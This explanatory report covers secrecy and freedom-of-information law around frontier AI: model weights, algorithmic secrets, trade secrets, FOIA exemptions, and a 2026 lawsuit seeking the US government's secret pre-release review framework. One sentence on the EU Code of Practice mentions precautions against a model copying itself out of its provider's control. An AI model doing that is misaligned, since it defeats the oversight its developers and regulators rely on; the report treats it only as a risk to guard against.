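# Freedom of Information and Secrecy in Frontier AI Development

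## What is kept secret in frontier AI development, and by whom?

Frontier AI development means building AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. A few companies do most of this work, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. They offer their models to the public and publish some results, but keep much of their method secret. Governments that test, buy or regulate these models also withhold some of the information they hold. Freedom-of-information (FOI) laws let anyone request records that public bodies hold, while laws on trade secrets and classified information protect some information from disclosure.

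The word "frontier" is relative. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer, et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, uses it for the most capable foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other products run on. Its examples from March 2025 included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, neither of which would qualify today. Legislators need a more stable definition, so they define frontier models by the computing power used to train them or by their test results.

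### Eight classes of information

Developers and governments hold many kinds of information about these models, and publication has different effects for each.

| Class | Who holds it | Who wants it | What disclosure could help | What disclosure could harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer; anyone at all after an open-weight release | Rivals, foreign states, criminals, researchers, small firms | Independent study, cheaper products | Use without safeguards or monitoring, with no way to recall the model |
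| Algorithmic secrets | The developer's researchers and engineers | Rivals, foreign states, academics | Faster science, more competition | A costly lead; cheaper routes to dangerous abilities |
| Training data | The developer and its data suppliers | Authors, auditors, rivals | Copyright claims, research on what models learn | Privacy, competitive position, model security |
| Capability and evaluation results | The developer, outside testers, government test centres | Regulators, customers, rivals | Better decisions on release and purchase | Test questions that leak into training; pointers for misuse |
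| Vulnerabilities | The developer, or whoever finds them | Defenders and attackers | Repairs | Attacks, if publication comes before the repair |
| Safety practices and incidents | The developer; regulators that receive reports | Regulators, researchers, the public | Lessons for other firms, accountability | Reputation; safeguards whose details help people defeat them |
| Compute and sites | Developers, cloud firms, utilities, local authorities | Residents, investors, rivals, foreign states | Planning for power and water | Bargaining position, physical security |
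| Government rules and contracts | Agencies and the companies that deal with them | Citizens, legislators, competing bidders | Fair treatment, democratic control | Tests that companies learn to game; security methods |

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A neural network passes data through layers of connected nodes, and each weight is the strength of one connection. Training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it.

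Stealing a model's weights saves a thief the large expense of data collection, research and training. The thief needs only enough computing power to run the model and some knowledge of its architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Bengio and colleagues estimate that development costs have grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020, which would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027.

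Companies guard model weights for legal as well as commercial reasons. Article 55(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to protect those models against theft, which means keeping some information secret. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the measures in the accompanying Code of Practice for meeting this duty: access controls, encryption, simulated attacks and precautions against a model copying itself out of the provider's control. The code covers unauthorised copying before the provider publicly releases or deletes the model, so a provider can still choose to release the weights openly.

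Developers have to judge how much protection is enough, and they take its drawbacks into account. One company warns in its framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), that a leak of weights able to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons "could be highly damaging", but it recommends only the second of RAND's five security levels for the first threshold for this capability. For models that can automate AI research, it recommends level four and says the whole frontier field must adopt that level.

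Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training or running models that give their holder an advantage. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, sorts these methods by the stage at which they apply. Some improve training, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean data. Others add abilities to a finished base model, and a third group makes a model run faster or answer better in use.

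The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice. A method may fit into a few sentences, and it exists in code, documents, messages and the memory of everyone who works with it. Participants in the RAND workshop said that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind most leading models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Stolen weights can be used immediately, but they provide only one model. A stolen method is of little direct use without chips, data and engineers, but someone who has all three can apply it to every model they build afterwards.

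To show the value of such methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite studies finding that algorithmic improvements halved the computing power language models needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Their other example, DeepSeek, is less clear-cut. The Chinese company's V3 and R1 models competed with leading US models on several benchmarks, and DeepSeek reported only $5.6 million in computing costs for V3's final training run. That figure left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. Good methods probably saved DeepSeek a great deal, but the $5.6 million figure does not measure how much.

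The RAND researchers consider it highly contested whether the world gains or loses when such methods spread, and they decline to say which ones companies should protect. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that governments and developers may need to restrict publication of high-risk methods, and says the security of these methods is probably more neglected than that of weights.

Training data are harder to keep secret, because developers scrape much of the material from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators. But outsiders usually don't know which sources a company used or how it filtered them. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies can have legitimate reasons to withhold this information, including intellectual property and model security, but point out that withholding it can also conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed work. Experiments have shown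 that filtering the data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats, but auditors who cannot find out what went into a model have trouble judging whether its developer took that precaution.

Developers also know how their models performed on internal tests and what safety problems arose during development. The gap between what developers and outsiders know is widest for models that a company uses only internally. Leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell, so researchers with access only to the public versions are studying weaker systems.

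### Trade secrets and classified information

Companies rely on trade-secret law to protect most of their valuable secrets. The U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) sets two conditions for protection under federal law. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. Information in any form can qualify, including formulas, methods, code and designs. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, adds that facts an employee has memorised on the job may also qualify, which matters in AI development because so much of the know-how is in people's heads.

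Trade secret law allows reverse engineering and independent derivation, so a rival may use the same training method if it developed the method itself. The first condition also gives companies a reason for secrecy besides the risk of theft, since a firm that talks freely about a method may lose its legal claim to it. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a repost of an older law-review article, calls trade secrecy the default protection for algorithms and source code, perhaps the only reasonable one for code, and a poor way to protect the public interest. Part of the problem is that outsiders can hardly test a company's trade secret claim without seeing some of the information that the claim lets it withhold.

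Classified information is information that a government has formally marked as damaging to national security if disclosed, and people need a clearance to handle it. The owner of a trade secret can keep it secret without an official's approval. A training method can matter greatly to national security and still be unclassified, because a private company developed it and keeps it on private servers. Much of what companies withhold may be neither classified nor a trade secret. For example, an embarrassing incident may have no value to a competitor and stay secret only because nobody is obliged to disclose it.

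### Four meanings of openness

People who call for "open" AI can mean at least four different things.

Publishing research means describing a method in enough detail for other specialists to learn from it or repeat it. An open-weight release lets anyone download the trained model, with or without its code and training data. Whether such releases help or harm safety is disputed. Telling a regulator means giving information to a public authority, often on the understanding that the authority will keep it confidential. Public disclosure typically covers a model's abilities, risks and testing, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much of this they disclose.

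A company can disclose any one of its model weights, data, methods or safety tests without the rest. It can release the weights and say almost nothing about the data, or describe its safety tests at length and keep its methods and weights secret. Calling a company "open" or "closed" is therefore not very informative without specifying what it discloses and to whom. The risks also depend on who receives the information. A regulator that learns of an unrepaired flaw can press for a repair, but publishing the same details also gives them to attackers.

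### From open publication to closure

Modern AI developed in a culture of publication. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way of training models on human preferences that later became central to making chatbots usable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that if one company had kept the preference-training method secret, a thief would have gained an advantage that compounded with every later generation of models. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but released only a small version, citing the danger of misuse. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model that November.

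OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 by nine months, and it withheld far more about GPT-4 in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models, but readers cannot tell how much each reason influenced the decision. The company also said it would share further technical details with additional third parties who could advise on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of transparency.

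Other researchers had to guess at what the report left out. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), written soon afterwards, criticized the report for lacking almost all the details needed to understand the architecture. It tried to estimate the model's size and data needs from published scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power.

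Bengio and colleagues attribute the main gaps in evidence about how developers build general-purpose AI to a lack of public information. They write that some developers are highly transparent, but that the public and policymakers generally know little about how companies develop, safeguard, evaluate and deploy the most advanced models. They acknowledge that protecting trade secrets sometimes requires limits on disclosure. Their evidence stops at December 2025, when several disclosure and incident-reporting schemes were too new to judge. Six months earlier, Bommasani and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in California, finding "systemic opacity in key areas", namely data acquisition, safety and security practices, testing before release, and effects after release.

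### When a company's secret becomes requestable

FOI laws bind public bodies. The main federal one in the United States is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), 5 U.S.C. § 552. The Tenth Circuit (2018), a federal appeals court, noted that FOIA generally does not apply to private companies, to people who receive federal contracts or grants, or to state and local governments, which have their own public-records laws. People can use FOI laws to request a company's secret information only once a public body holds a record of it.

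The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Forsham v. Harris* (1980). A group of private physicians and scientists ran a long study of diabetes treatments on about $15 million of federal money, and reported that certain drugs raised the risk of heart disease. Critics wanted the raw data. The government had a legal right to see the data and even to take permanent custody of them, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had relied on the published findings when it proposed new warning labels. The majority nevertheless held that FOIA covers records an agency has obtained, not records it merely could have obtained. The FDA had audited the study and copied a small sample of the data, and the critics did get the data that the FDA had reviewed.

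The Department of Justice's *Treatment of Agency Records Maintained For an Agency By a Government Contractor* sets out the current two-part test for agency records. The agency must have created or obtained the material, and it must control the material when the request arrives. Files that an agency moves to a contractor's warehouse remain agency records. But holding a company's papers may not be enough to count as control. The Department of Justice summarises a case about records of political donations by the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against the requester because the Federal Housing Finance Agency had the power to use the records but had never done so. The judges wrote that satisfying curiosity about private companies' internal decisions "is not the aim of FOIA".

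Public access to records about frontier AI depends largely on how officials do their work. The public cannot use FOIA to get a training log that stays on a developer's servers, even if an agency had the right to demand it. If the developer sends the log to a federal testing centre and the staff there rely on it, the log has probably become an agency record, which anyone may request but the agency may still withhold under a FOIA exemption. If officials instead read the log on the company's own screens and take no copy, a requester can ask only for whatever they wrote down.

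## How does a US freedom-of-information request work, and what can be withheld?

Under FOIA, which GovInfo's *Title 5* prints in full, "any person" can request records about a frontier model that a federal agency holds, including a reporter or a rival company. The requester has to describe the records well enough for staff to find them, but doesn't have to give a reason. An agency must post a released record online once people have requested it three or more times. A company should therefore assume that competitors will also read any of its papers released to a journalist.

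### Which bodies are agencies

The Act applies to every federal "agency", which includes executive departments, the military, government corporations, independent regulators and any other "establishment in the executive branch". CAISI (now CAISSI), the centre that tests frontier models for the US government, is part of the Department of Commerce, so the Act covers it. The Act does not cover Congress or the federal courts, and the states' records laws have their own exemptions.

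It can be less clear whether new AI bodies are agencies subject to the Freedom of Information Act. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to review advances in AI and advise the President and Congress. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, alleged that the commission had held at least 13 meetings and received more than 100 briefings in private. EPIC requested the commission's records and then sued. The government argued that the commission was not an agency because it only gave advice and had no substantial authority of its own.

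The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected that argument in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Judge Trevor McFadden relied on the wording of the law that created the commission, which placed it "in the executive branch" and called it an "independent establishment", matching FOIA's definition of an agency. Another part of the same law set up a commission on cyberspace and expressly exempted it from FOIA, so Congress could have exempted the AI commission too if it had wanted to.

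The government had borrowed its argument from cases about the White House, where courts do consider what a unit does. FOIA covers White House units with substantial independent authority, but not the President's immediate staff or units whose sole function is to advise and assist the President. In 1971 the D.C. Circuit held that FOIA covered the Office of Science and Technology because it also evaluated federal programmes. McFadden limited this test to bodies close to the President, and thought the commission would have counted as an agency under it anyway. An administration would have a better case for keeping its AI review files out of FOIA if the President's personal advisers ran the reviews than if the Department of Commerce did.

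The ruling let EPIC's claims go ahead but did not order the release of any particular document. EPIC won a second ruling in June 2020 under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which opens the work of advisory bodies to the public while it is still going on. Law & Crime reported in *Federal Judge Orders National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to Open Meetings* that McFadden ordered the commission to open both its meetings and its records to the public.

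### From request to lawsuit

An agency has 20 working days to decide whether to comply with a request and to tell the requester why. It must then release the documents "promptly", but the statute sets no specific deadline for this. The agency can take another ten working days in "unusual circumstances", such as a very large volume of records or the need to consult another agency. If that isn't enough, it can ask the requester to narrow the request or agree to a different timetable.

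Journalists, universities and noncommercial scientific institutions pay only for copying and get the first hundred pages free. Commercial requesters also pay for the time staff spend searching for and reviewing records. The agency must waive or reduce the fees if disclosure is likely to add significantly to public understanding of what the government does and the request is not mainly commercial.

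A requester can apply for expedited processing, and the agency has ten days to rule on the application. The requester must show a "compelling need", which means either that someone's life or safety is under imminent threat, or that the requester's main activity is disseminating information and the public urgently needs to know about something the government is doing. Judges consider whether the matter is pressing now, whether delay would damage a significant interest, and whether the request concerns federal activity. McFadden found that EPIC had plausibly met all three conditions, because the commission was still preparing its recommendations and the public could influence them only before they were made.

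A successful applicant is still only entitled to processing "as soon as practicable", with no fixed deadline, though courts have occasionally set one. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a brief in the group's lawsuit over the secret federal rules for reviewing frontier models, lists cases in which judges set a deadline because the records would soon have been stale. These include requests about the census before the count closed and about an impeachment before the trial ended. The group's lawyers are seeking such an order themselves, but concede that preliminary injunctions are uncommon in FOIA cases.

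Staff then search for the records, making reasonable efforts to include electronic files. They only have to look for records that already exist, because FOIA doesn't give anyone a right to an explanation or to an analysis the agency never carried out. For example, FOIA doesn't require CAISI to tell a journalist whether a model is safe, but staff can act on a request for every evaluation of that model the agency received between March and June.

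If only part of a record is exempt, the agency must still release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt passages. It must normally mark how much it deleted and under which exemption. Since 2016, agencies have also had to apply a foreseeable-harm rule, which lets them withhold information only if they reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest that the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure.

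After a refusal, the requester has at least 90 days to appeal to the head of the agency, who has 20 working days to decide. If the agency misses one of these deadlines, which is common, the requester can go straight to court. EPIC made its first request, to the Department of Defense, in February 2019. By December the parties were still arguing over whether the commission had to answer at all, and McFadden counted at least three deadlines that the department and the commission appeared to have missed between them.

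In court, the judge reviews the agency's decision afresh, and the agency must justify what it withheld. The requester is at a disadvantage because only the agency has read the documents. Since *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a 1973 D.C. Circuit decision, judges have therefore required a Vaughn index, in which the agency describes each record it withholds and the exemption it claims. An entry might describe a two-page email from a tester to a director about a developer's risk threshold, withheld under Exemption 5. The judge can also read the records in private. A requester who substantially prevails may recover legal fees, even if the agency released the records voluntarily after the suit began.

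### Classified records, secrecy statutes and internal advice

FOIA has nine exemptions, of which four matter most for AI. Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified in the interest of national defence or foreign policy, under criteria that the President sets by executive order. Marking a document "sensitive" does not meet that standard. According to Protect Democracy, the June 2026 order on frontier models classifies only the benchmarking method for deciding which models the review covers. Officials could refuse a request for that method under Exemption 1, and judges usually defer to officials' predictions about national security. It is less clear how far officials may classify a private company's own research.

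Under Exemption 3, an agency can withhold information that another statute requires it to keep secret. That statute must either leave the agency no discretion, set particular criteria for withholding, or name particular types of material to be withheld. If Congress passed it after the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009, it must also expressly cite Exemption 3. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 qualifies, and it protects indicators of cyber threats and defensive measures that companies share with the government under its terms. Exemption 3 is attractive to companies because the foreseeable-harm rule does not apply to it, so a requester cannot overcome it by showing that release would be harmless.

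This protection depends on a temporary law, which lapsed on September 30, 2025, and which Congress restored after about six weeks. When Protect Democracy filed its brief on September 1, 2026, the law was due to expire again at the end of that month, and the Senate had passed a bill to extend it to December 11. Companies that share a vulnerability during a lapse would have to rely on other exemptions.

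Exemption 5 covers memos and letters within or between agencies that the government could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit. These include lawyers' confidential advice, as well as opinions and drafts less than 25 years old that officials exchanged before reaching a decision. Supporters usually argue that officials will not write frankly if they expect their advice to become public. The exemption generally does not cover the final decision, or facts that staff can separate from the advice. In *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), the Supreme Court applied it to draft opinions even though they were the last ones the agencies wrote on a proposal that later changed. A federal tester's draft assessment of a model would probably qualify as well, but the developer's own report would not, because it is not a memo from one official to another.

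### Exemption 4 and business secrets

Most of what a frontier developer gives the government would come under Exemption 4, which protects trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from a person outside the federal government and that is "privileged or confidential".

Courts disagree about what a trade secret is under FOIA. Some use an old, broad definition that covers any information that gives a business an advantage over competitors. *Exemption 4*, a guide from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, contrasts this with the D.C. Circuit's narrower 1983 definition, which requires the information to relate directly to the process of making a product. In the 1983 case, the court held that health and safety data from clinical studies were not trade secrets. By the same reasoning, an unpublished training method is a trade secret, but the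 results of a test for dangerous abilities probably are not.

Companies can still claim that such results are confidential commercial information, and this has been much easier since 2019. Before then, courts had mostly used a test from the 1974 case *National Parks*. Information was confidential if its release was likely to cause "substantial" harm to the supplier's competitive position or impair the government's ability to obtain necessary information in future. The D.C. Circuit later limited that test to information that companies had to submit. Information they submitted voluntarily was confidential if they would customarily keep it from the public.

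The case that ended the *National Parks* test began when the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper investigating possible food-stamp fraud, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each grocery shop received from the programme. The lower courts ordered release because it would not cause the retailers substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court reversed them in June 2019 by six votes to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and provides it to the government "under an assurance of privacy". The company does not have to show any harm.

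The majority did not decide whether the second condition is necessary. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* told agencies how to apply the decision, which had overturned more than forty years of precedent. In its training slides, the department calls it "sound practice" to consider both conditions while the law is uncertain. Even so, the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *DOJ Issues FOIA Exemption 4 Guidance Following Argus Leader* (2019) that an agency need not have promised anything when it received the papers. Justice Breyer, in partial dissent, would have required "genuine harm" to the owner's economic or business interests, because he feared that the public would otherwise lose information to "convenience, skittishness, or bureaucratic inertia".

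The change matters less for frontier AI than it may seem, because developers mostly submit their models for federal testing voluntarily. Federal courts in Washington, where any requester may sue, already applied a rule close to the new one to voluntary submissions. *Argus Leader* matters more for information that a future law might force companies to hand over.

*Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*, a July 2024 paper by the legal scholar Varadarajan, describes two appeals-court decisions that could limit what agencies withhold under that exemption. In one, *CREW v. Department of Justice* (D.C. Circuit, 2023), the Bureau of Prisons had refused to name the companies that supplied it with pentobarbital for executions, because bad publicity might cost them business. The court held that information is commercial only if it concerns trade or profit "in and of itself", and not merely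 because its release might embarrass a company and hurt its sales. Lower courts have applied similar reasoning to complaints about Juul e-cigarettes, employers' diversity figures, and a company's compliance training and internal analysis of misconduct.

The other decision, *Seife v. FDA* (2022), concerned the foreseeable-harm rule, which did not apply in *Argus Leader* because the newspaper had filed its request before Congress passed the rule. Some trial judges have since reasoned that Exemption 4 protects confidentiality itself, which any release destroys. Under that reading, the rule places no real limit on the exemption. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, disagreed, holding that the exemption protects the supplier's commercial or financial interests and that the agency must show foreseeable harm to those interests.

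Varadarajan calls these decisions "a promising path forward", and they do give requesters an argument. But the requester in *Seife*, a science writer, lost. He wanted the redacted parts of clinical studies of a muscular dystrophy drug, which the FDA had approved over the objections of its own reviewers. The court accepted that releasing the redacted details would harm the manufacturer by helping its competitors, and noted that FOIA has no exception for disclosures that would serve public health. A frontier developer with several well-funded rivals could make the same argument about competitive harm for almost any technical detail. As of early 2024, the Second Circuit was the only appeals court to have ruled on the question.

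Companies have two further protections outside Exemption 4. The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1905, makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority, punishable by up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. FOIA's exemptions normally allow an agency to withhold information but don't require it to. But the D.C. Circuit has held that the Trade Secrets Act covers at least everything that Exemption 4 does, so an official who decides that the exemption applies usually cannot choose to release the material. The foreseeable-harm rule also makes an exception where another law prohibits disclosure, and an agency can argue that the Trade Secrets Act is such a law.

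Executive Order 12600 also requires an agency to notify the company that supplied the material before releasing anything that may fall under Exemption 4, and to give the company a reasonable time to object. If the agency still decides to release the material, the company can file a reverse-FOIA suit asking a court to stop it.

### Would companies share less?

The argument for broad protection is that the government needs information that companies can refuse to give. Varadarajan, who wants the exemption narrowed, accepts that Congress meant it to encourage cooperation by giving private parties some assurance that their proprietary information would be protected. The argument is especially strong for frontier models, because a developer that fears publication can decline a voluntary test, send a shorter report, or let officials read the results only on its own screens. The public would then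 have no document to request, and the tester would know less about the model.

Critics answer that confidentiality by agreement defeats the purpose of the Act. In *CREW*, the judges warned that a business and the government could hide nearly anything by agreeing to keep it secret. Some company submissions are also the best evidence of whether an agency is doing its job. Journalists and watchdog groups have used FOIA to seek Boeing's submissions on the 737 Max after two fatal crashes, and Amazon's warehouse injury records.

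It is hard to know how much companies would hold back. They gave agencies large amounts of data during the 45 years of the *National Parks* test, but often because the law required it, so we can learn little from that record about voluntary testing. Developers also have reasons to cooperate that don't depend on secrecy, such as government contracts and the hope of avoiding stricter rules. The argument for protection seems strongest for training methods and unrepaired flaws, where publication could do direct damage. It is much weaker for an account of how a company decided that its model was safe to release, and Exemption 4 does not protect a company's wish to avoid criticism.

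### A hypothetical request for an evaluation report

Suppose a developer voluntarily gives CAISI a 40-page evaluation of a model before release, under an agreement that promises confidentiality. Two months after the model goes on sale, a journalist requests the evaluation. The outcomes in the table are estimates.

| Pages | Contents | Main exemption | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Cover letter and summary | 4; 6 (personal privacy) for some staff details | Mostly released |
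| 3–9 | Model design, training methods, computing power | 4, as trade secrets | Withheld |
| 10–18 | Scores on capability and safety tests | 4, as confidential commercial information | Published scores released, most others withheld |
| 19–25 | Questions and answers from biology and hacking tests | 4; 1 if the government supplied classified questions | Withheld |
| 26–30 | Flaws not yet repaired | 3 if shared under the 2015 cybersecurity law; otherwise 4 | Withheld |
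| 31–36 | Safety staffing, approval procedure, account of a failed test | 4, but open to challenge | Largely released, perhaps after a lawsuit |
| 37–40 | Launch plan, prices, customers | 4 | Launch date and public prices released, the rest withheld |

The journalist would probably get about ten readable pages. The developer could not easily claim that scores it had already published were confidential. To withhold the unpublished scores, the agency would have to explain how a competitor could use them. That is easy if the scores reveal a weakness in a product the company sells, and harder if they concern a version it has withdrawn.

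The journalist would have the best chance of getting pages 31 to 36. The number of people on a safety team, or the name of the committee that approved the release, is only loosely connected to trade, and under *CREW* the prospect of bad publicity is not enough to make such information commercial. The developer would reply that its safety process is part of how it makes the product. A judge might well let the agency withhold a test procedure that rivals could copy, but order it to release the account of who knew about the failure and when.

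If the journalist also asked for CAISI's own memo on the report, Exemption 5 would cover the staff's opinions and recommendations, and Exemption 4 could still apply to the developer's figures in the memo. The D.C. Circuit held in a 2023 case about the 737 Max that a company's information keeps its protection when officials copy it into their own documents. But the Reporters Committee cites a case in which a court refused to treat an audit of a hospital's billing as information "obtained from" the hospital, because the auditors had added their own analysis. CAISI would therefore have a weaker claim under Exemption 4 for the results of any tests it ran on the model than for the developer's figures.

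None of this would happen within 20 working days, because CAISSI would first have to notify the developer and wait for its objections. The journalist could sue once that deadline had passed, and the developer could sue if the agency decided to release pages the developer wanted to keep secret.

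## Why are the US rules for reviewing frontier models secret?

The US government reviews some frontier models before their release, under rules it has shown to several AI companies but not to the public. Protect Democracy sued in September 2026 to obtain the rules under FOIA, and on October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found. Officials have said little in public about why the rules should stay secret, so the legal grounds for withholding the records are the fullest explanation they have given.

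### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It applies to "covered frontier models" but does not define them. Instead, it gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process that would set the threshold, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency makes the determination (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, 2026).

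The order gave agencies the same 60 days to create a voluntary framework with AI developers, and it did not classify this framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered. If so, the developer can give the government up to 30 days of access before anyone else outside the company gets the model. The framework also provides for trusted partners, which are organisations cleared for access before the general release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in May that a draft of the order called for the government to get at least 90 days, instead of up to 30.

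Trump's order disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, but developers soon had reason to doubt that the arrangement was voluntary. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, within ninety minutes. It restored access to Mythos 5 for selected trusted partners before lifting the controls on June 30. Hendrix (2026), in *Declaration of Justin Hendrix in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion*, puts the number of partners at about 100 and notes that the government has not published the annex that names them. Protect Democracy alleges that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its newest models to partners the government had vetted. Officials were therefore deciding who could use frontier models more than a month before they finished the framework.

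The order also called for a clearinghouse through which companies and the government would find and repair software vulnerabilities. The White House announced it on July 14 as GOLD EAGLE. Officials said in the press release that it was already receiving reports of vulnerabilities from several industries, but they did not name any participating company, the terms of participation or any law authorising it. Participants appear to rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from liability when they share information about threats. At the launch, a senior official acknowledged that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress let that law expire.

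### A finished framework that only some companies saw

On August 3 a White House official told reporters the framework was finished by its deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official would not describe the contents, and said "just because things are unclassified" the White House was not going to "broadcast them to everyone".

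The next day, White House staff went through the framework with invited companies. According to Semafor, they told the companies that they would not publish it and that they planned a public event later in the month to promote it. The White House did not answer Semafor's questions about its reasons. The executive order did not require it to publish the framework, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* pointed out.

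Some of the contents leaked within hours. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Models under review would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Several officials would take part, with no single agency in charge, and they wanted companies to submit versions as close to release as possible.

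The leaked terms also limit employees' access to a model during the 30 days. Nolan takes these employees to be the developer's own staff. If so, the framework restricts how companies use unreleased models internally, which many earlier proposals for AI regulation did not do. Nobody outside the process can check this reading without the text.

### The request and the lawsuit

On August 7, Protect Democracy sent requests to the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates cyber policy from within the White House. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the framework's text, participating companies and legal authority, and for GOLD EAGLE's terms, participants and legal authority.

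ONCD replied ten days later that it would need more than 20 days because it had "limited resources". In a sworn declaration filed with the lawsuit (Protect Democracy, 2026), the group's lawyer said that the office had not ruled on expedited processing or committed to any date, and that she had appealed the next day. The shortage of staff was probably real. The Office of the National Cyber Director's *Quarterly FOIA Report* (2026) for January to March lists 239 backlogged requests and 65 processed requests. At that rate, the office would need about eleven months to clear the backlog, even if no new requests arrived.

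Protect Democracy sued on September 1. Its *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the court to order expedited processing. The group wanted the documents by September 30, when the 2015 cybersecurity law was due to expire, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. It also argued that developers release new frontier models every few weeks or months, so officials might apply the framework several times before an ordinary FOIA case ended. The group did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

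On September 15 the two sides filed a joint status report that narrowed the request to four categories. Protect Democracy no longer asked for the identity of every company taking part, but it asked for documents identifying the trusted partners. ONCD answered for all four defendants on October 30 with a letter and a Vaughn index. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to produce key documents despite its September agreement with the group.

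The breakdown below follows Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but its article summarises the letter and index Protect Democracy posted.

| What Protect Democracy asked for | What the government identified | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the framework | One seven-page document dated July 31, 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
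| Trusted partners | 28 records totalling 46 pages, dated June 25 to September 17: emails and one Commerce letter to AI companies | 1, 3 and 4 |
| Legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE | One seven-page draft of an executive order dated May 24 | 5 |
| GOLD EAGLE terms given to companies | No record described as such | None |

ONCD withheld all 60 pages, saying it could not reasonably separate any part for release. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's claims.

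### How strong are the claims?

The government's case for withholding is strongest for the May draft, because the draft is unfinished and includes a discussion of legal powers between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. But the draft is also the only record the government cited on its legal authority, and it predates the signed order by nine days. Either the four agencies have no later document setting out the programme's legal basis, or their search did not find one.

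The trusted-partner records are harder to judge. The government claims that it derived the names from confidential customer lists that companies gave ONCD for national security purposes. Companies commonly keep customer lists private, which meets most of the *Argus Leader* test. Protect Democracy can reply that a company's customer list is different from the government's list of organisations it has cleared. The company supplied the names, but officials decided who would get early access, and the group wants to examine that decision. A judge could accept the claim for the full customer lists and still ask why the approved names are confidential, especially if some partners have announced their access themselves.

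The claim under Exemption 3 is puzzling for both the framework and the partner lists. The government relies on the 2015 cybersecurity law, which covers threat indicators and defensive measures. A list of partners is not obviously either one, and neither is a set of review rules that officials wrote, although some passages in the rules might describe defensive measures. If the court accepts the claim, the foreseeable-harm rule will not apply.

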